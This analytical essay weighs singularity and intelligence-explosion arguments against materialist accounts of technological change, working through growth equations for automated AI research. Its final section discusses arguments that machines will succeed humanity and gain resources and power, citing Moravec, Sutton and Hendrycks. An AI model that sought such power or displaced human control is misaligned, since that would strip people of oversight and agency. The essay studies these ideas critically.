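# Can Arguments for a Technological Singularity Be Reconciled with Materialist Accounts of Technological Change?

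## What "singularity" and "materialist" mean here

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technological change becomes so fast, or so different in kind, that past trends are no longer a guide to what comes next. The usual proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones, at an accelerating rate. Some people who expect this also expect a post-biological successor, meaning a population of machines, or of humans turned into machines, that takes humanity's place as the main agent of history.

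Materialist accounts of technological change explain which technologies a society develops, and how those technologies affect it, in terms of how the society produces things: its energy, tools, property, classes and institutions. The best known is historical materialism, the theory of Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels. Many who hold such accounts call the singularity an ideology, in the critical sense of a belief that survives because it serves certain interests or hides how a society works.

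More engineering knowledge would probably not end the dispute. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about history and how technology changes over the long run, rather than about the machines.

An AI that does a laboratory's research could start an intelligence explosion. It would read the results of last week's experiments, propose new ones, write the code and train a replacement that is a little better at all of this. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops that could drive the explosion, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and AI will probably take it over first. The production loop has the longest delays because it requires new factories.

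The same laboratory can also be described as a factory whose product is a better machine. A company owns it, and a utility supplies its power. Shareholders and lenders paid for its chips, which other companies made, and if the lenders stop lending, the experiments stop. Both descriptions are accurate, and in November 2026 one company fitted both within two days. On the 19th, Anthropic held the largest stock market flotation in history, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). On the 20th, one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

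That proof is a fair measure of where AI stands in December 2026. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) counts it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems that mathematicians have solved with AI since September. OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks, with Alpöge steering the search and Claude outpacing him towards the end. It is less clear how much this implies about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop more capable AI systems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous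 problem* (2026) notes that the work resembles the mathematical optimisation used to improve models, but that such ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

### Four senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept accelerating and changing the way people live. The trend seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He devoted only one sentence to the subject and did not give a date, propose a mechanism or mention thinking machines.

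In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function has no limit, not even infinity, and comes arbitrarily close to every value. If von Neumann chose the term carefully, he was thinking more of lost predictability than of infinite speed. His emphasis was different again in *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), where he traced the crisis of his time to an environment for technical progress that had become "undersized and underorganized": the globe was too small, and its political units too unstable, for the explosive power that people would soon command. That explanation is closer to a materialist account than to a prediction about superhuman minds.

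He was not the first to extrapolate history to a breaking point, either. Fisher and Severini trace the idea to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction and later extended it to thought. Adams expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest, a date that has now passed.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the term its modern meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress, and argued that the essence of the singularity is instead the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, in networks that "wake up", in humans closely coupled to machines, or in biologically improved brains. Natural selection tests a solution by whether the animals that use it survive,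 while humans can test it in their heads thousands of times faster. Vinge reasoned that minds able to do this even faster would surpass humans roughly as far as humans surpassed other animals, and that from then on "our models must be discarded". He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Four different claims run through this history, and people who attack or defend "the singularity" often slide from one to another.

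The mildest meaning of "singularity" is accelerating change, in which technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. The intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, is the narrower claim that intelligent machines would design even more intelligent ones. The unpredictable horizon is Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what minds greater than ours would do. The mathematical asymptote is the literal meaning, in which progress becomes infinite at a finite date.

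The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained early on about this muddle, observing that the first three of these claims support each other when stated modestly but tend to contradict each other when stated boldly. If technology follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive and what the world will be like in 2099, then the world after AI is not unforeseeable. And if progress shifts to machine speed once AI arrives, the old curve cannot hold.

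The asymptote is easiest to see in a calculation that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes over from Yudkowsky and others. Suppose chip designers need two years of thinking time to double the speed of computers, and suppose that machines do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. Ordinary exponential growth never does this, however steep it looks. The difference lies in one number. If technology X grows according to

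dX/dt = gX^φ,

where g is a positive constant, then φ = 1 gives exponential growth for ever, and any φ above 1 gives infinity at a finite date.

Physics forbids a literal infinity, as Chalmers grants, but critics shouldn't rest their case on that, as they sometimes do. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) collected nine meanings of the term and found few people, if any, who believe in infinite progress. An equation that goes to infinity at a finite date can still describe growth well for a time, and that date then marks the point where some other process must take over. One of Sandberg's nine meanings is this kind of change of regime, a shift to new forms of organisation. It gets less attention than the others, though a Marxist would recognise it most readily.

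Chalmers uses "singularity" only for the intelligence explosion itself. Separate terms for the period of transformation and its supposed cause are useful because either could occur without the other. An intelligence explosion might stall for lack of chips before it changed much outside the laboratory, and cheap energy might transform an economy without any superhuman machine.

### Two materialisms

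In the philosophy of mind, materialism is the view that thought is a physical process. Most arguments for a singularity rest on this view or something close to it. In a typical example, Chalmers argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that reproduces the brain's behaviour would be artificial intelligence.

Chalmers defends the singularity argument although he has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, the view that conscious experience is not physical. He can do so because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and a system that designs better chips changes the world whether or not it feels anything. The argument therefore assumes only that a machine could copy whatever brains do to produce behaviour, which is a weaker claim than full materialism. Someone who believes that a non-physical mind steers the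 neurons, and that no machine could do the same, can still reject this premise. Chalmers sees little evidence for that position but does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

Historical materialism is the view that how people produce their means of life explains the main features of their societies and the main changes in them. The encyclopedia article *Historical Materialism* notes that Marx and Engels first set this out in *The German Ideology*, written in 1845 and 1846 and unpublished until 1932. Marx stated it briefly in a preface of 1859. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, explanation runs mainly from material production to social forms, and from there to forms of consciousness. "Material" here refers to labour, to people remaking the world with their hands and skills, and has little to do with what minds are made of.

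A person can therefore hold either view without the other. Someone may think that every idea is an event in a brain and also that climate, sexual desire, or a few hundred scientific geniuses made history what it is. Much writing on the singularity similarly combines materialism about the mind with a non-materialist account of history. The premise of the intelligence explosion, in Yudkowsky's wording, is that "intelligence has always been the source of technology". This is consistent with materialism about the brain, but it gives intelligence the role that Marx gives production. Conversely, a Catholic who believes in the immortal soul may conclude that the ownership of land explains feudal law better than theology does. Economic causes work through people's need for food and desire for possessions, whether or not those desires are purely physical.

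Marx held both views, which is one reason people confuse them. A Marxist can agree that the brain is a machine, which is one premise of the argument for a singularity, without accepting any of the argument's account of history, which is what the dispute is about.

### Marx's terms in a bakery

Three of Marx's terms are indispensable, and a bakery is enough to explain them.

The productive forces are whatever people use to produce. In the bakery these are the oven, the mixer, the building and the flour, together with the bakers' strength, skill and knowledge of how dough behaves. The relations of production are about who owns and controls these things, and who works for whom. In an ordinary high-street bakery, the proprietor owns the oven and the loaves, and the bakers work for a wage. In parts of medieval France, the lord owned the village oven, and the villagers had to bake in it and pay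 him. The same brick oven could be used in either setting, under different relations of production.

A mode of production is a lasting way of organising production, such as feudalism or capitalism, that extends beyond any single business. If the bakers buy out the proprietor and run the shop as a cooperative, they change the relations of production there, but the mode of production is still capitalism because they still buy flour at the market price, pay rent and lose customers to cheaper bakeries.

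In the laboratory, the chips, the power supply, the software and the researchers' knowledge are productive forces, while the shares, the loans and the employment contracts belong to the relations of production. Marx divides the productive forces into means of production, such as tools and land, and labour power, the human capacity to work. The AI is hard to classify because the company owns it as the proprietor owns the oven, yet it does the baker's job. How full automation would affect capitalism depends a good deal on whether AI counts as means of production or labour power.

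### Three kinds of discontinuous transition

Both sides speak of breaks in history, often without saying which trend is broken. A discontinuous transition is a departure from the earlier trend and can take three forms.

Suppose an economy grows by 2 per cent a year and so doubles about every 35 years. Its level of output might jump, with a cluster of inventions doubling output within five years before growth falls back to 2 per cent. Its growth rate might change lastingly, rising to 20 per cent and staying there, so that output doubles in less than four years each time. Or the kind of society might change, as when serfs become wage workers or machines take over the decisions that owners and governments used to make. In that case, growth may barely change for a while.

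Machine intelligence could overtake human intelligence without accelerating. Sandberg describes a "linear" takeover in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises along a straight line. Because people pay little attention to differences between machines that are all less intelligent than they are, and because the range of human intelligence is narrow, the machines seem to stand still for decades and then suddenly overtake people.

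One can also accept acceleration without accepting discontinuity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that careful accounts of the singularity combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and cites the physicist Eric Chaisson as someone who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, the arrival of superintelligence need not matter more than earlier steps in the growth of complexity. He may be right, but an event that is routine on that scale can still be a discontinuity in human history, for example by putting an end to wages.

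The distinction also determines what counts as evidence. Reliable output statistics, where they exist, can show a jump in output or a new growth rate, but they cannot by themselves show that one kind of society has replaced another, since that depends on who owns what, who does the work and who makes the decisions.

### What "reconciled" could mean

Two views can fit together more or less closely, and three tests separate the cases.

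One is consistency, meaning that both could be true at once. Historical materialism, as defined above, sets no upper limit on how fast productive forces can grow, and the definition of an intelligence explosion does not specify who owns the machines. Some versions of the two views will therefore easily meet this standard. It is a weak standard, though, because even unrelated theories, such as a theory of tides and a theory of grammar, are consistent with each other.

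Support requires more, namely that one view give reasons to expect what the other predicts. Vinge held that if the singularity can happen it will, even if every government opposes it, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban merely hands that advantage to someone else. Fisher and Severini point out that this argument was missing from Vinge's first statement of the idea in 1983, and that it concerns human society rather than technology. Without the superhuman minds, it is a claim that competition forces rivals to mechanise, which many Marxists would accept. They would object to Vinge basing it on humanity's "natural competitiveness". No change of ownership would relieve pressure that comes from human nature, whereas another mode of production might slow or end a race driven by capitalism.

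Where a version of the singularity argument is inconsistent with a version of materialism, we can still ask what each side would have to give up to make the rest consistent. A believer in the singularity might have to give up the claim that it is inevitable, or the strong form of the horizon claim, that the future after the singularity is wholly unknowable, because a theory of history that still held then would tell us something about that future. A historical materialist might have to accept that a theory about how people produce their means of life stops applying when people no longer do the producing.

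## The argument that AI research could accelerate itself

People design machines by thinking, so a machine that thinks better than people do should design better machines. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay that later writers usually date to 1965, gave this argument its classic form. In numbered steps it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
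2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that one would arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

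The first three steps are hard to fault, since step 1 is a definition, step 2 is a plain fact about engineering, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 doesn't follow, because a machine might design a successor that is only slightly better, which designs one that is better by a smaller margin still, until the improvements dwindle to nothing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) single out this sentence of Good's and reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop.

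### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers supplies the missing steps. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
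4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The timings are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

Chalmers supports premise 1 by appealing to evolution as well as to brain emulation. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Premise 2 depends on whether the method people first use to build AI can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but refining the process doesn't create more intelligent people, and copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning is different, because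 engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

Recent events have made these two premises easier to accept. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The systems still fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do.

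Chalmers supports premise 3 by induction: if each machine can build one that is more intelligent than itself by some fixed proportion, then enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. This requires what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to resist it.

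In his own example of how it might fail, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is cleverer than its designer, as Good imagined, and the series never ends, but the gains compound to no more than about 21 per cent.

Chalmers thinks returns are more likely to grow than shrink. He suggests that small differences in ability between people can lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence because the comparison does not isolate what intelligence contributed. Turing also had colleagues, electronic components that other people had developed and, after the war, a government laboratory that paid for the work. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues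 that Chalmers's growth assumptions are scientifically implausible.

Chalmers's argument needs only some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as curing diseases. It does not need intelligence to be a single thing, and here Chalmers is more careful than his critics often acknowledge. The link could be weak, however. Cunningham and colleagues raise a modern version of this worry, that AI systems might improve quickly at optimising AI research but not nearly as fast at work of wider economic value.

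### An equation for research

Whether the proportionality thesis holds is a question about quantities, and economists had an equation for such questions before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, in what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The rate of improvement is proportional to research labour raised to one power, multiplied by the current level of technology raised to another, and these two powers are what matter most for the argument.

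The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Two laboratories may run the same experiment, and a large team spends much of its time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by about 52 per cent, and multiplying it by ten makes discovery about four times as fast.

The positive exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers pick the easy improvements first, so each further percentage gain takes more work. If β is 0.4, then each time technology doubles, the growth rate produced by the same researchers falls by about a quarter.

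With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows. To keep growth steady in this example, the research workforce must grow by about 59 per cent each time technology doubles. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, and better technology does not automatically produce more of them.

AI changes that last part. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out, if A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, and AI does all the research, then the amount of research labour is

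L = CA,

where C is the computing power devoted to research. Double the efficiency, and the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Technology now appears twice on the right-hand side of the equation, because existing ideas affect how hard the next ones are to find and because better technology means more researchers. In the example above, steady growth required 59 per cent more researchers each time technology doubled, and this feedback supplies 100 per cent more. Growth therefore accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If β were 0.8 instead of 0.4, steady growth would require about 150 per cent more researchers per doubling, but the feedback would still supply only 100 per cent more, so growth would slow.

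So full automation of research guarantees a feedback loop but not an explosion, because the loop accelerates only if λ exceeds β. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the study of stability. It places the tipping point where gains in research productivity balance rising difficulty, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. Similarly, Chalmers observed in 2010 that a system well below human level could in principle start the process if it were good at improving itself.

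Automation would also bring a large one-off increase in the research workforce, which would make progress jump even if it did not keep accelerating afterwards. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

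A weakness of the equation is that it treats researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the research done per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform. Ord similarly calls the standard model a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more effective.

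The treatment of duplicated effort is also open to question. A constant λ means that doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion whether it starts with a thousand workers or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because research can absorb more workers only if someone can divide it into separate useful tasks and combine the results. Its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

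### A worked example

Setting the constants to 1 leaves the growth equation that Ord takes as standard,

dA/dt = A^r,

in which r stands for 1 + λ − β. Let A start at 1 and measure time in years. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2. With β at 0.8, r is 0.8.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 0.74 years | 0.69 years | 0.65 years |
| Second doubling | 0.85 years | 0.69 years | 0.56 years |
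| Third doubling | 0.98 years | 0.69 years | 0.49 years |
| A after 2.5 years | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| A after 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| A after 5 years | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. The times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into five years, the date of the asymptote. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and A grows for ever at a declining percentage rate.

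The curves look alike at first. The explosive case completes its first doubling only about five weeks before the one that fizzles. The date of the asymptote is also very sensitive to r. It falls at 1/(r − 1) years, so an r of 1.1 would put it ten years away and an r of 1.01 a hundred.

In Chan and colleagues, and in Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, r instead means the returns to research, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's notation that is λ/β. The threshold is still 1, because λ/β and 1 + λ − β both pass 1 when λ passes β, but the numbers differ everywhere else. Our accelerating example has an exponent of 1.2 and returns to research of 1.5. If λ stays at 0.6 and the reported returns are 1.2, the exponent is only 1.1 and the asymptote is twice as far off as in our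 example.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the standard equation, anything faster than exponential growth has an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a by-product of writing returns as a power of A. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = A log A.

This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rises slowly with the number of AI researchers, A, in proportion to its logarithm. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. In the long run, A grows far faster than any exponential, but it is finite at every date.

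If A grows at a rate f(A), a small step dA takes dA/f(A) of time, and adding up all the steps from the starting level to infinity gives the time to the asymptote. For A^1.2 the total is five years. For A log A it is infinite, so there is no asymptote. Even Ray Kurzweil preferred this slower curve, because he thought a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge.

This matters little on its own, since few functions fit into the narrow gap between the two kinds of growth. Ord's more important point is that differential equations treat feedback as continuous, while real improvements arrive in rounds. A loudspeaker howls when a microphone picks up its sound and feeds it back. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps that last about a tenth of a second, too short for the ear to notice. A round of AI improvement can take months or years. Ord calls the length of a round the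 generation time.

It turns out to settle whether there is an asymptote. Two conditions are necessary, and together they are enough:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
- The gains must add up to an infinite total.

The chip designers whose doublings took two years, then one year, then six months, meet both conditions. Ord traces that example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. But if the rounds last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the times add up without limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the gain in each round. If the times shrink only slightly faster than that, even tiny, diminishing gains can produce an asymptote, as long as the gains add up without limit.

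So the generation time has to fall quickly towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the training process takes months, and replacing the machines that use light to print the most advanced chips could take decades. The faster loops improve too little of what makes AI better to continue without the slower ones. If a laboratory cut its full cycle to three months but no further, it would complete forty rounds in ten years, each with a finite gain, so the total gain would also be finite.

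Ord suggests that progress might instead start out exponential, at the pace of human research. Automation would then shorten the rounds, so the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, assuming that each round still improved AI by a similar proportion. Growth would then level off as AI approached some limit.

This does not make the process safe or slow. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. But the result does make it harder to confirm from a few years of rapid growth that an asymptote is approaching. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after is faster than exponential, but if the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, the curve would have no asymptote. Measured returns above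 the threshold are evidence for an explosion, but not proof, because the outcome depends on later growth.

### Why nobody takes the infinity literally

Sandberg found few people who believe in infinite progress, and Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models does. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports that Chan and colleagues interpret the infinity in their equations as the point where the model breaks down.

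Ord lists several limits that could cause the breakdown. There are limits to what even a perfect reasoner could know without experiments, to what silicon chips can do, to the current kind of neural network and to the available training data. An explosion might stop at any of these, perhaps long before it reached the physical limits that Chalmers had in mind. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that such frictions will bend the curve into an S shape well before any singularity, but adds that nobody knows at what point they will start to slow automated AI research.

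This is less damaging to the argument than it sounds. In the worked example with r at 1.2, A passes 100,000 after four and a half years. If the equation failed at that point, it would still have described a 100,000-fold rise more accurately than an exponential would. To show that the explosion will be small, a critic has to show that the limits are close to AI's current level.

Some measures, however, can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose engineers track how long a system works, on average, before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable on a certain type of task, that average becomes infinite, while the share of correct answers only reaches 100 per cent. Ord warns that the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean flawless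 performance on the kind of tasks in the test, not infinite intelligence.

### Software, chip design and chip production

The equations do not specify what improves, but this matters a lot to anyone who thinks that material production drives history. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, which depend on factories to different degrees.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training methods or data, and the company runs the improved system on the chips it already has. Chan and colleagues focus on this loop because a company can put a better system to work on research almost immediately. The experiments still use chips and electricity, but the loop can continue without more of either.

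In the chip-design loop, AI does the intellectual work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. A factory has to make the chips before a better design is of any use, so this loop needs working factories, and sometimes new equipment in them, but it does not need ever more factories.

In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build the plants that make the chips that run the AI. Davidson and colleagues point out that acceleration would be much easier to achieve if robots could do all of this work, because twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones, and any improvement in their design would increase output further.

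That is why they rate this loop the likeliest of the three to sustain acceleration by itself, at roughly 80 per cent, against 65 per cent for chip design and 50 per cent for software. These are rough judgements, and they don't account for any human decision to slow down. By these estimates, the software loop, which could run fastest and most privately inside one company's data centres, is the least likely to sustain acceleration, while the likeliest loop requires mining, construction and power generation on a growing scale.

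The economists Trammell and Korinek, in a review of what full automation would do to the economy, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth on its own. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not cause it alone. A materialist could reasonably take some encouragement from this, since it makes automated production the surest source of explosive growth.

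The loops can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic channel, in which higher output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years.

### What the argument assumes about society

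The argument assumes very little. Jones's equation includes researchers and technology, and the AI version adds computing power, but neither includes owners, wages or governments. Good's reasoning about the explosion also leaves them out, although his famous essay does consider what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth and cost. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of producing human brains was easier. Good answered that the machine could be ultraintelligent for perhaps double the cost. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he expected that people would no longer need to work. He thought the outcome, utopia or extermination, would depend on how the machines handled the problem, but he did not discuss in that passage who would own them.

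Later writers acknowledge that society could interfere, but they mostly keep this possibility outside the main argument. Chalmers lists it among the "defeaters" that could prevent an intelligence explosion. He thinks human or machine motives are the most likely obstacle. He discusses resources only briefly, arguing that foreseeable energy supplies should last for many generations of AI+ and that something similar applies to money and other social resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) treats institutions mainly as something that would fail to keep up with technology. It compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

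Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more explicit that its forecasts describe what happens if AI companies keep pursuing what they see as their short-term interests and social factors do not slow them down. This is a reasonable way to isolate the technical question, but it also describes a particular kind of society, in which private firms compete and nobody stops them.

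The argument is stronger because it assumes so little. If the exponent is above 1 and stays there, objecting that capitalists own the laboratory does not refute the argument, because the same arithmetic would apply if the workers or the state owned it.

Materialists object that the constants still depend on social conditions. C depends on what investors will pay for and what the power grid can deliver. λ depends partly on how people organise research, since rival companies that keep their results secret will repeat each other's experiments. In the example with r at 1.2, λ matters more than C. Halving the computing power delays the asymptote from 5 years to about 7.6 but does not remove it, whereas reducing λ from 0.6 to 0.3 brings r down to 0.9, so there is no explosion.

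## The argument for a successor to biological humanity

The prediction of an intelligence explosion is about how fast machines will improve, while the prediction of a post-biological successor requires only that they eventually do what people do for less money. In the worked example above, the explosive curve reaches 32 after two and a half years, and the one that fizzles reaches it after five. If machines became cheaper to employ than people at 32, the slower curve would delay humanity's replacement by two and a half years. Only a curve that flattened out below that level would prevent it.

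The argument runs:

1. Minds do not depend on a biological substrate, so a machine can do whatever a brain does.
2. Machines will come to do what people do at lower cost.
3. Competition rewards whoever uses them.
4. So control and resources will pass to machines.

Premise 1 has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a machine can match what brains achieve. Chalmers assumed only this, and the prediction requires nothing more. In the strong form, a machine can also have experiences, or even be the same person as someone who once had a body. Whether the strong form is true matters for judging whether the result would be good.

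### Moravec's robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the classic version of the argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that culture is information people store outside their genes, and that it evolves much faster than genes do. Until now, it has needed living humans to carry it. He argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will "find itself out of a job". He called the resulting world "postbiological".

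To support premise 1, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on the machine. This thought experiment is meant to establish the strong form, but it can't do so alone, because someone who doubts that simulations have experiences will say that the patient faded away while the machine went on talking.

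In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to have the computing power of a reptile in the 2000s, a mammal in the 2010s, a primate in the 2020s and a human in the 2030s. He extrapolated from a thousandfold improvement in machine calculation every twenty years, or one doubling every two years. This is ordinary exponential growth rather than an intelligence explosion. Robots start to design their own successors only at the last stage.

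In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot* (1999), Moravec argues that competition drives each step because every advance will bring wealth and competitive advantage to those who make and use it. He cites as a precedent the agricultural civilisations that absorbed their tribal neighbours, even though village life suited human instincts better. A materialist could give the same explanation, because in it a way of producing things spreads by outcompeting others, whether or not anyone prefers it.

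Moravec thought humans who lost out to machines could still live comfortably. In the 1993 essay, the owners of fully automated companies go on collecting dividends, but voters, who refuse to be lorded over by hereditary capitalists, tax the robot industries and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Robots cannot vote, and their makers build corporate law into their software. People may turn themselves into powerful machines only if they give up their pension, their vote and their right to live on Earth. The future belongs to the unconstrained minds that spread through space, while humans stay on Earth and live on their pensions.

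Moravec expected the superintelligent companies to study their customers closely enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". But these customers are also the voters who set the companies' taxes. Apart from the laws built into the software, he gives little reason to think the voters would keep control of those taxes.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward, put the case more briefly to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable.

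His first step is political and serves the same purpose as premise 3, since nobody can call a halt if nobody is in charge. The last step is the weakest. Sutton himself remarked in the same conversation that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. The people who do control them seldom gained that control by being the most intelligent.

History is ambiguous on this point. In a 2023 debate with Sutton, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that there are virtually no recorded cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But *Marxist Transhumanism?* (Noonan, 2021) cites Moravec's *Robot* for the observation that societies rarely survive intact after contact with technologically more advanced ones. Both claims can be true, because European colonisers were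 no more intelligent than the people they conquered but had ships, guns and states that could pay for them. Colonial history therefore supports a version of Sutton's last step in which equipment and organisation decide the outcome, and intelligence helps only to the extent that it supplies them.

Relations between species are a better precedent for him. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that gorillas and tigers are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends entirely on us.

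### Selection among machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also makes an argument from natural selection, which does not rely on intelligence attracting power. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, and none of them requires DNA. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three. Companies build different systems, developers reuse code, data and designs from one version to the next, and customers adopt some systems more than others.

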